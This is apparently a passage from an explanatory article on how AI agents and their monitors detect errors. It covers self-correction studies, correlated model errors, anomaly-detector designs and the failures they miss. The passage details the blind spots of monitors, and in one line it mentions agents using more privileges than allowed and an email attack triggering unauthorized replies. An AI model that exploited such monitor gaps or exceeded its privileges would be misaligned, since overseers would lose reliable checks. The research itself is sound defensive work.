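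Song's percentages are approximate because a program matched findings to planted errors, and it could credit a finding that pointed to the right line without identifying the error. The records of the same-model reviews also don't include the raw output, so those results can't be checked against it.

### Errors that every copy shares

Suppose a run contains 20 errors. Twelve are caused by a misconception that every copy of the model shares, and the other eight are slips. Each checker catches each slip with probability 0.8, independently of the other checkers, but never catches an error caused by the misconception.

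| Number of copies checking | Slips noticed, on average | Share of all 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 32% |
| 2 | 7.7 | 38% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 40% |
| No limit | 8 | 40% |

For k copies, the share is 0.4 × (1 − 0.2ᵏ), which never exceeds 0.4. The second copy adds about 6 percentage points and the third just over 1. Each added copy also produces more false alarms. If each copy independently flags 10 percent of sound steps and the system acts on any flag, three copies together flag about 27 percent of them.

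A second checker helps much more if its misconceptions differ from the original model's. Suppose it is a different model that notices slips as well as the original does, and can also notice six of the 12 shared errors, each with probability 0.8. Together with one copy of the original model, it catches 12.5 errors on average, or 62 percent of the total.

Real errors roughly fit this division into visible and invisible ones. Slips arise partly by chance, so another pass may avoid them, but misconceptions come from what the model learned, which is the same for every copy. For example, in *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models in many languages, most models translated competently between well-resourced languages but were close to guessing when judging whether a sentence was grammatical, and they leaned towards accepting faulty sentences. Many of the faults were ones that native speakers often make.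 If a mistake is common in the training text, a model is likely to treat it as normal both when it writes and when it checks.

### What the 2023 experiments measured

Early studies of self-correction reported large gains, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains depended on access to the correct answers. In those studies, researchers checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the revisions once it was right, so the model had to retry wrong answers but didn't have to identify them.

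Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without the answer key. CommonSenseQA, the second test in the table, has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | One round of unaided review | Two rounds of unaided review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
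| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, which Huang and colleagues tested only without the answer key, also lost accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

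The wording of the review prompt also affected the results. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, and asking a model to find problems may push it towards one of them. GPT-4-Turbo lost between 2.5 and 9.5 points on these questions after one round, depending on which of three prompts it received. GPT-3.5's drop from 75.8 to 38.1 percent may therefore reflect how easily a prompt could change its answers as well as how poorly it detected errors.

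A review can also look useful because its prompt contains instructions that the first prompt lacked. An earlier study had reported a large gain from self-correction on a writing task with required words. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 percent and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 percent. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) similarly points out that improvement after outside feedback, such as a search, a test run or a comment from a person, does not show that the model could have found the mistake alone.

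Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured error detection separately from correction by showing three older models their own wrong solutions to maths problems and asking whether each was correct. GPT-3.5 recognized 137 of its 168 wrong solutions, a DeepSeek model 17 of 30, and Claude 3 Haiku 15 of 148. When asked to check and correct its wrong solutions, Haiku fixed 43, nearly three times as many as it had recognized, perhaps because it solved the problems again. Li did not report how often the models rejected correct solutions, so GPT-3.5's high score could mean that it can tell wrong solutions from correct ones, or that it tends to answer "incorrect" in either case.

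Results for newer models are more mixed than the title of the 2023 paper suggests. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without outside help. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. These results again don't separate noticing an error from fixing it. One model, however, clearly failed to notice many of its errors. OLMo-3-7B answered 533 of 1,319 maths problems correctly, then had to decide whether to keep or change each answer. It explicitly chose to keep 869, so it approved at least 336 wrong answers, and the review corrected none of them.

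### The same error in the model's own text and in a user's

A model might miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it doesn't apply knowledge that it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own earlier output, from which the model continued, or in the user's message. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

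The test covered 14 open non-reasoning models, meaning models not trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. On maths problems based on GSM8K, they reached the right answer 88 percent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 18 percent when it was in their own output. Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of the second rate to the first. It averaged 64.5 percent across models and tests. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference, because the models could correct the same error in a user's message.

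Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, most of which show polished answers without corrections. In five common sets of training examples, the typical answer contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent without further training. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those two sets reduced it by 76 percent.

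Tsui also found that the internal activity of two small models differed consistently between the two conditions. On the GSM8K problems, shifting the Llama model's activity towards the pattern for a user's text raised its success rate after errors in its own text from 2 to 26 percent. A random shift of the same size had no effect.

Passing work to another copy turns the model's own text into someone else's, but the gain is much smaller for natural errors than for planted ones. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The models could usually recognize the planted errors, but many of the natural errors may have come from gaps in their knowledge, which presenting the text as a user's does not fill.

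*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), published around the same time, seems to contradict the blind spot. In its experiment, seven models each began a solution, another model inserted an error after about 100 tokens, and the original models continued as if they had written the error themselves. All seven sometimes recovered, including models with no special training in long reasoning. Some openly corrected the mistake, while others returned to the right figures without mentioning it.

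| Model | Correct on GSM8K without a planted error | Correct after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

The two experiments' results agree more than their conclusions do. Silver and colleagues stress that models can recover from errors in their own text, while Tsui stresses that they do so much less often than when the same error comes from a user. In both experiments, ordinary models usually fail to recover, and reasoning models do far better. In Tsui's test, reasoning models corrected errors in their own text almost as well as a user's errors, or even slightly better. Silver and colleagues caution that their planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Many were local changes that contradicted the problem statement, such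 as a moved decimal point, and were closer to slips than to a wrong plan.

One part of the 2023 result therefore holds less well for reasoning models. They often catch slips while writing the first answer, so a later review has fewer slips to find, and a larger share of the remaining errors are misconceptions.

### Errors in long agent runs

When an agent works through a long task, its mistake may be dozens of steps back by the time anyone checks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs of single agents in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. LLM judges then read the rest of the run and recorded whether the agent ever acknowledged that something had gone wrong.

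In 38.5 percent of these runs, agents never noticed the first mistake. When they did notice it, they usually did so after an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues describe these figures as directional because they rest on smaller samples than the study's other results.

Whether an agent noticed its own mistakes had little to do with whether it succeeded. Software agents overlooked the first mistake in 76 percent of cases but still completed the task 72 percent of the time, because tests exposed the fault and confirmed the repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but completed only 19 percent of the tasks, with less feedback to guide a repair. The bus briefing has no tests or error messages, so the researcher agent would have to notice a wrong number in a note on its own.

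Another model could read the log and look for mistakes instead, which is the intended job of a reviewer agent. Rahman and colleagues gave six models 1,423 of the runs and asked each to decide whether a run contained a mistake and, if so, to find the first one. The table shows results for two of the six models. The last column is calculated from the published scores and the number of runs of each kind.

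| Judge and type of run | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, computer use | 98% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 92% | 51% |

GPT-5.5 found most failures by flagging most runs. Claude Opus 4.6 left most correct software runs unflagged but missed two thirds of the failures. Rahman and colleagues summarize each judge with an F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of flags that were right. The best scores were 70 percent on software and 88 percent on computer use. Flagging every run would have scored about 68 and 86 percent, so the models barely improved on this baseline on these long runs. They did better on the science runs, which averaged only 10 steps. The best score there was 80 percent, compared with 54 percent for flagging every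 run.

Locating the first mistake was harder still. No judge found the exact step in more than 27 percent of the failed software runs or 32 percent of the failed computer-use runs, although the best came within three steps about half the time. All six judges now have newer successors, which may do better.

Training on labelled examples can help a model notice errors without making it larger. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card, to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect. Most steps are correct, and a model that approved them all would still earn half the reward for its labels if that reward averaged its accuracy on correct and incorrect steps. The researchers multiplied the two accuracies instead, so approving every step of a failed run earns nothing for the labels. Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger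 judges. When used to choose among an agent's finished attempts, it raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on a set of computer tasks and from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on a set of software repairs. On scientific data analysis, which was not part of Scout's training, the gain was 3 points.

### Different models and fresh evidence

Using a different model as the checker, instead of a copy of the same model, should help only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

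The same pattern appears when models estimate or predict numbers. In the study of rough estimates, the correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from one model and 0.591 for answers from different models. Even at the lower correlation, 30 answers would be worth only about 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Unforeseeable events surprise every forecaster, which makes some correlation unavoidable but does not explain why it is so much higher for models.

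Better models may make this problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several tests and found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate. Upgrading both the writer and the reviewer could therefore reduce the total number of errors but increase the share that the reviewer misses.

Different models still find partly different errors when they review finished work. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the work. One review by a fresh copy of Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57 percent of the planted errors, while two reviews by fresh copies of Opus found 43 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another company, found only 20 percent of the errors per review,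 fewer than a fresh copy of Opus. Other models also raise false alarms of their own, such as flagging a real software tool as nonexistent because they don't know about it.

A weaker model can be more useful if the system only has to compare answers. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models where to click on a screen to carry out an instruction, and treated disagreement between two answers as a sign of error. A second answer from GPT-6.1 exposed 17 percent of that model's wrong clicks. An answer from a different, cheaper model exposed 61 percent, although it also flagged more clicks overall. The cheaper model only has to choose another place to click, whereas a reviewer in Song's experiment would have to understand why the click is wrong. However, disagreement doesn't show which of the two answers is right.

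A checker can also look at new evidence instead of rereading the same answer. In the same study, Shi and colleagues let a model choose a rough location and then look at an enlarged view of that part of the screen. This reduced wrong clicks by 65 percent for Gemini 3.8 and 41 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, though the change for GPT-6.1 was not statistically clear. Taking a vote among three clicks on the original image reduced errors by at most 13 percent. These results suggest that a closer look at the source helps more than repeated attempts, although they measure how often the models clicked correctly, not whether they flagged their errors.

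A model's answer sometimes contains the evidence of its own error. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 to list and count the shapes in 50 crowded images, it produced a perfect list for 20 of them but gave the wrong total for 19 of those 20. One answer listed 173 shapes and gave a total of 188. A short program that counts the listed shapes catches this contradiction every time, using almost no compute and without being subject to the model's errors.

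For the bus briefing, the most useful new evidence is the table itself. A reviewer agent that receives the table and the question, but not the researcher's note, has to find the number of buses in service for itself, and its answer can then be compared with the draft. Withholding the note matters because Gong and colleagues found that a wrong draft can lead a reviewer to the wrong answer on a question it would have got right alone. The check still fails if the reviewer misreads the column in the same way as the researcher, which is more likely if both run on the same model.

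## How anomaly detectors watch agents, and which errors they miss

The most common kind of anomaly detector, the one-class detector, learns from one class of examples, healthy runs. Developers record these runs and represent each step as numbers that capture features such as the time it took, the tool the agent called and the length of the output. The detector learns which values are usual. In a new run, it scores each step by its distance from those values and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

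For a single number, the distance can be how many standard deviations it lies from the average. If healthy searches take 4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second, a search that takes 9 seconds scores 5. For several numbers, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for numbers that usually rise together. If longer outputs usually take more time, a slow step with a long output scores lower than an equally slow step with almost no output.

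Developers set the alarm threshold using healthy runs held out of training. If they accept false alarms on 5 percent of healthy runs, they take the highest score from each held-out run and choose the value that only 5 percent of those scores exceed. They have to count runs rather than steps because a single high-scoring step triggers an alarm. If each healthy step had an independent 1 percent chance of triggering a false alarm, about 26 percent of healthy 30-step runs would contain at least one.

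A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports results for a monitor that measures how much a coding agent's actions repeat in cycles. At a strict threshold, it raised no false alarms and caught 11.3 percent of failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2 percent, and 86.4 percent of its alarms were correct. But in a simulated deployment on the same kind of runs, the monitor's lift was 1.02, and a lift of 1 normally means no improvement over a trivial baseline. Most alarms at the looser threshold were probably correct because most of the runs failed.

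### One monitor, step by step

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a one-class monitor that scores each step while the agent works. The basic version turns each step into 43 numbers. The first 32 summarize the text by its three-character sequences, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Four describe how uncertain the model was about the tokens it produced. The other seven cover the action, including its type, duration, output length and any error.

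The monitor then uses an echo-state network to predict the numbers for the next step from the steps so far. This network has fixed random connections that keep a fading memory of earlier input. Dubey trains only the last layer, which turns this memory into a prediction, and uses only healthy runs. Training takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional network trained in full.

After the next step, the monitor compares its prediction with what happened. It divides the error in each number by the usual error for that number on healthy runs, and squares the largest result. It averages this value over several networks and rescales the average to get a surprise score, z, which is around 0 for an ordinary step.

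One surprising step may mean only that a website was slow. The monitor therefore adds up the surprise over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

The monitor subtracts a constant allowance, k, at every step so that small fluctuations don't accumulate. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the total from going negative during a long quiet stretch and hiding later anomalies. Statisticians call this method a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and have used it since the 1950s to detect when a production process starts to drift.

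The researcher agent in the earlier loop keeps searching for a nonexistent fleet report. In this invented run, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 4.

| Step | Action | Surprise z | Calculation | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the bus operator's website | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Searches for the fleet report | 1.4 | 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Repeats the search | 1.8 | 0.9 + 1.8 − 0.5 | 2.2 |
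| 4 | Repeats the search | 1.6 | 2.2 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | Repeats the search | 2.1 | 3.3 + 2.1 − 0.5 | 4.9 |

The alarm comes at step 5. A rule applied to each step separately, requiring a z of at least 3, would not have raised an alarm at any step. A single slow page with a z of 3 would raise the sum from 0 to 2.5, and five ordinary steps with a z of 0 would bring it back to 0.

Dubey keeps a separate sum for each of the three groups of numbers and compares the largest sum with the threshold. A change in the four numbers that measure uncertainty would barely affect a single average over all 43. Preparing and scoring the numbers takes less than a millisecond per step.

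A sum needs time to grow. Dubey compared the monitor with a Mahalanobis detector, which has no memory of earlier steps, on 1,002 runs with injected errors. The monitor caught 40 percentage points more of the failures when at least nine steps followed the error, but only 9 points more when at most three steps did.

### Which errors it catches

Dubey injected errors into live agents using real tools and measured how many the monitor caught. The table gives the range across up to nine sets of runs.

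| Injected error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors that cascade | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document from a search | 0–20% |

The monitor did best on errors that change what the agent does. An agent that receives the wrong document usually quotes it and moves to the next step, as it would with the right one. Dubey added nine measurements of content, including whether a search result is relevant to the query, and the share of content errors caught rose from 27 to 58 percent. The monitor still missed slow changes of goal, because each step differs only a little from the one before.

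The same pattern appears on ATBench, another project's benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs. The monitor caught 51 percent of cases in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4 percent of those involving inaccurate information.

The monitor can't catch a wrong value that looks plausible. When the researcher agent writes 1,240 instead of 420, it calls the same tool, takes about as long and produces a sentence of almost the same length as it would with the correct number. Dubey concludes that no monitor of this kind can detect such an error without an outside reference, such as the table itself.

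Language models that read the logs have a similar difficulty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent systems and asked models to name the fault from the log of a single run. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was right in 24.8 percent of cases. Some faults, such as a failed tool, leave an error message, but a model may be able to recognize altered tool output only by comparing it with a clean run of the same task. Supplying a clean run helped with some faults, raising detection of oversized responses by up to 55 points, but it didn't help when a safety check had approved a request it should have blocked.

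An LLM judge and an anomaly monitor can each catch errors that the other misses. Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge a sample of runs, and it caught 55 percent of the failures, with false alarms on 5 percent of sound runs. It recognized all 21 changes of goal but only 18 percent of one kind of corrupted tool result. The monitor caught every corrupted result of that kind in the same runs.

Injected errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting agent failures, planted faults in recorded runs, but the editing left a mark. A simple rule that looked for the mark found every fault in one set, so the paper did not count those results as evidence about real failures. Dubey injected errors while the agents were running, which avoids this problem, but the agents didn't make those errors themselves.

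Dubey also collected 30 runs without injected errors, raising the model's randomness to provoke mistakes. Eleven failed: seven ended without an answer, three contained invented counts, and one mixed in unsupported material. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random failed run above a random healthy one, was between 0.31 and 0.42. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1, so the failed runs tended to look more normal to the monitor than the healthy ones, though eleven failures are too few for a reliable estimate. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or only a tool call caught all seven unfinished runs, with no false alarms.

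Unfinished work is hard to detect when the agent ends with a fluent reply. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines this problem in 660 customer-service runs, 64 of them successful. In most of the failures, the agent stopped too early and handed the customer to a human. The paper compares one-class detectors built from the successful runs with simpler methods.

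| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activity inside the agent's model just before each step | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Detection of repeated cycles | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 |
| Judgment of another language model | 0.433 |

Counting the steps in a run detected failures better than comparing the text or asking a judge, which called 99 percent of the runs failures. A detector that does no better than a step count has therefore learned little about what went wrong. The model's internal activity gave a better signal, but only someone who runs the model's weights can access it, which excludes customers of closed models. Even this signal's score fell to 0.624 on failures without a tool error.

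The text detector's score also depended on which model played the customer. In another set of runs, the detector scored 0.805 when GPT-4o wrote the customer's messages and 0.547 when a local open model wrote them, with the same agent in both cases.

### Moving a monitor to another model

A one-class monitor learns what is normal for one agent in one setting. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs by a small Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model with the same tasks, tools and injected errors. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and it raised alarms on 75 percent of the healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. The errors were therefore detectable, but the Llama model's ordinary behaviour differed enough from Qwen's to set off the original monitor.

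A monitor can also rank runs fairly well and still catch few failures at its alarm threshold. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another research group, Dubey's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745 but caught only 4.8 percent of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms. One reason was that 61 percent of the failed runs ended within three steps of the error, which left little time to catch it.

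Developers therefore have to collect healthy runs again after changing the model, and often after smaller changes. This especially burdens teams that switch models every few months. Fitting the detector takes seconds, but someone first has to determine which of the new runs are healthy.

### Checks that recompute the answer

Some errors break a rule that an ordinary program can test. Dubey wrote one check that recomputes a total from the tool results the agent received, and another that confirms the agent made every tool call the task requires. Neither check uses a threshold or examples of normal runs, so they don't need to be recalibrated when the model changes.

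Dubey compared these checks with the monitor on the same runs. Recomputing the totals caught 60 percent of failures, and adding the check for required calls raised that to 96 percent, with no false alarms on 63 correct runs in either case. The monitor caught 54 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63 correct runs, or 17 percent.

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which gave the checks an advantage. On 120 new runs with the checks unchanged, recomputing the totals caught 54 percent of failures, and the two checks together caught 93 percent, with no false alarms on 64 correct runs. Zero false alarms in 127 correct runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent. The checks also caught all 110 failures by a Llama model without adjustment. Because the checks were this reliable, Dubey used them instead of the monitor to choose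 runs for an experiment in rolling back and retrying.

The results depend on tasks whose answers a program can recompute. A program could check the briefing's total for buses delivered to five depots by adding up the five figures, but it couldn't recompute a judgment about whether the city's electrification plan is realistic. The check for required calls also requires the developer to know in advance which calls the task needs, which is rarely the case in open-ended research.

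A check that is too general can miss even a simple factual error. Dubey also tested a program that requires every amount of money in an agent's answer to come from a tool result or a calculation on one. A similar rule for the bus briefing would accept 1,240 because that number appears in the table, in the column for orders. To catch the error, the program would have to check that the number came from the column for deliveries, which is the one the question refers to.

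A third check tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can produce. It raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46 percent of corrupted-context cases, nearly always within one step. It would not flag the bus table, because the table itself is correct.

### Detectors that cover the whole system

A monitor that follows one agent may miss a problem in how several agents work together. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2026) applies anomaly detection to the log of an entire multi-agent system. It uses autoencoders, networks that are trained to compress their input into a few numbers and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal logs rebuilds unusual ones less accurately, so the rebuilding error serves as the anomaly score. One autoencoder processes measurements such as duration and token counts, another processes the text the agents produce, and a third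 combines the two.

The researchers trained the system on more than 2,000 simulated healthy runs for each application, then tested it on equal numbers of healthy and faulty runs. The combined detector caught 77 percent of failures on average, with false alarms on 27 percent of healthy runs, but results varied widely by type of failure. It caught 94 percent of cases in which a malicious website sent agents from one link to the next, with 6 percent false alarms, and 65 percent of hallucinations, with 12 percent false alarms. When someone had planted false information in the agents' database, it flagged 61 percent of the faulty runs and 65 percent of the healthy ones, which is worse than guessing.

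On the poisoned database, the detector that read only text caught 71 percent of faults with 28 percent false alarms. It did better than the detector that also used durations and token counts, which carried almost no information about that fault. Having a language model recheck flagged runs removed about 60 percent of false alarms on average. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The researchers expect the detector to need retraining after some changes to an application, such as replacing a tool.

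Detectors can also check the pattern of messages. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a system as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as edges. A language model, helped by specialized classifiers, examines the behaviour of each agent or tool, the content of each message, and whole paths through the graph. In an email assistant, for example, a path from the agent that sorts incoming mail to the agent that writes replies might show that an attacker's email has triggered an unauthorized reply.

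Flagging every unexpected path would cause many false alarms, so He and colleagues have the language model propose dangerous paths and security experts revise the list. An attack that follows the same path as legitimate work can be detected only from the content of the messages. In the bus example, the number also takes the expected path, from researcher to writer to reviewer, so the graph looks normal. He and colleagues demonstrate their method on two systems but report no detection rates.

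### Forecasts and trained auditors

Some detectors learn from failed runs as well as healthy ones. *ProMAS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both to estimate the risk of a step before the agent takes it. It sorts the changes that steps make to a conversation into a fixed number of types, then counts how often each type followed another in failed and successful runs. These counts give the share of failures for every pair of types.

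During a new run, a small network predicts how likely each type of next step is, and the system calculates risk by averaging the types' failure shares, weighted by these probabilities. If one type has a probability of 0.7 and a failure share of 0.2, and another has a probability of 0.3 and a failure share of 0.8, the risk is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The system raises an alarm when risk rises suddenly above a minimum level or is very high. It checks for sudden rises because risk tends to increase gradually in long conversations even when nothing is wrong.

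On the Who&When runs, the system located the decisive error in 23.0 percent of cases after reading an average of 27 percent of the log. MASC, which waits for each step and, like GUARDIAN, also corrects the errors it flags, located 21.6 percent after reading 42 percent. Forecasting therefore saved time with no apparent loss of accuracy, but it failed to locate the decisive error in more than three quarters of cases. Every run in Who&When had failed, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would interrupt a run that was going well.

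*AgentForesight* trains a language model with 7 billion parameters to read the log after every step and either let the run continue or raise an alarm that names the faulty step and the responsible agent. The first stage of training uses pairs of unfinished logs that differ by a single step. The model learns to let the run continue when the log ends just before the decisive error, and to raise an alarm when the log ends with that error. A second stage rewards the model for naming the right agent and a step close to the actual error.

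In tests on maths, coding and research tasks, the auditor found the exact step in 59.5 percent of failed runs and raised false alarms on 2.4 percent of healthy ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, found the step in 54.0 percent of failed runs but raised false alarms on 43.2 percent of healthy ones. The training therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms. The auditor's F1 score for exact steps was 77.4 percent on maths and 78.9 percent on coding, but only 48.7 percent on research tasks.

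The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in ordinary use. The researchers' set of healthy runs excluded successful runs with any invalid tool call or any step that seemed to depart from its stated goal. Agents often make such slips and recover, and an auditor is most likely to interrupt those runs unnecessarily. Running an auditor of this size after every step also takes far more computation than running a monitor like Dubey's.

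How early a detector can raise an alarm also depends on the task. On unfinished logs of coding runs, the live detectors in *CatchBench* had average AUROCs between 0.534 and 0.818, but on customer-service runs the best reached only 0.645. A good result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about performance on another.

### Results on newer models

Most of these tests used small or older models. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced these.

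Ma and colleagues had teams of agents solve 200 escape rooms. Each puzzle in a room requires a series of actions, such as reading a clue, solving a maths problem and using a tool. The program that generates the rooms has the right result for every action, so it can label each action right or wrong without human judgment. About one action in five was wrong. The table gives the best result for each kind of training.

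| What the detector learned from | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| No examples (a Gemma model judges the action) | 0.60 |
| Healthy actions only | 0.70 |
| Healthy actions and 5% of the labelled errors | 0.80 |
| All labelled actions | 0.88 |

A score of 0.70 means the best one-class method rated a wrong action as more anomalous than a right one 70 percent of the time. Examples of errors helped a great deal, but a team deploying a new system usually has few of them, and labelling individual steps by hand is expensive.

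The methods were barely better than chance at detecting planning errors, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across methods when an agent chose the wrong puzzle to work on next. Such a choice looks like any other and is wrong only because of how the puzzles depend on one another.

Detectors also tended to miss more of the errors that began a chain, catching up to 4 percentage points fewer of them than of the same kinds of error overall. In some cases, they caught 12 points more of the errors in the middle of a chain than overall. For methods trained without examples of errors, errors that later ruined a puzzle were often harder to detect than harmless ones.

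Errors were also generally easiest to detect in runs by DeepSeek-R1 and hardest in runs by the GPT models. For one detector based on a language model, the AUROC differed by almost 0.38 between them. Methods trained on labelled errors varied less between models.

### Unusual is not the same as wrong

A one-class detector measures how rare something is, and rarity is only loosely related to error. An agent may do something unusual because the task is unusual. If the bus operator's website is down and the researcher agent finds the delivery figures in the minutes of a council meeting, it will use different tools, take longer and produce different text than usual. A detector may flag this work even though it is good. *ProMAS* warns that a detector trained on past runs may treat valid but unconventional reasoning as an error.

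In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) measured how often this happens. They had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, including arcade games, server management and report compilation. They then changed the environment, for example by delaying an observation or altering what an action does, which made some programs fail while others still worked. A monitor learned the usual ranges from 20 normal runs of each program and checked for departures from them.

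In two games and the server task, the monitor missed between 0 and 18 percent of failures and raised false alarms on at most 3 percent of runs in which nothing had changed. These rates are excellent by the usual measures, but the monitor also raised an alarm in 52 to 69 percent of cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked, so it detected change much better than failure. A simpler rule that raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their usual number missed 7 to 9 percent of failures and flagged at most 11 percent of the programs that still worked.

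That rule works only where a program can check whether it succeeded. In the reporting task, the programs couldn't check whether their reports were correct, and the general monitor missed 61 percent of the failures.

Conversely, anomaly detectors can miss errors that occur so regularly that they look normal. Solomon and colleagues found that their combined detector caught only 65 percent of biased answers, with false alarms on 33 percent of sound runs. They suggest that the bias comes from the model's training data, which makes biased and unbiased logs look alike. GPT-4o, used as a judge, caught 93 percent, with false alarms on 11 percent of sound runs, so a model that evaluated the meaning of the answers could detect the bias.

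Errors that every copy of a model shares are especially hard for anomaly detectors to catch. If the researcher, writer and reviewer agents all misread a table in the same way, none of them asks for a correction and the run finishes on time. A detector that looks for disagreement or delay would score that run as healthier than one in which the reviewer noticed the mistake and sent the draft back.

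Such an error can also enter the training data. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 runs that ended without complaint, and 300 of them contain a misread table that no one noticed. The detector then learns to treat misreading the table as normal. Collecting more runs the same way doesn't help, because the share with misread tables stays the same. The developer has to compare the runs with the correct answers before training the detector on them.

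Checks written for a particular task can avoid both problems if they test what the task depends on. Cao and colleagues had told some agents to include checks in their programs, and in the reporting task, the checks in 16 new programs by OpenAI's Codex missed 95 percent of failures. When the researchers explained that the agent would be called back to repair the program only if a check failed, new checks by Codex missed none of the failures and flagged 9 percent of the programs that still worked. The true miss rate could be as high as 37 percent, because the failures came from only 12 kinds of change. Checks by three open models given the same explanation still missed at least 84 percent of failures.

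## When a noticed error is replaced by another error

An agent that receives another agent's work decides whether to change it and, if so, what to replace it with. Suppose the reviewer agent doubts that 1,240 buses are in service. It opens the table, subtracts the 420 buses delivered from the 1,240 ordered, and writes 820, the number not yet delivered. The reviewer was right to doubt the original figure, but the briefing is still wrong.

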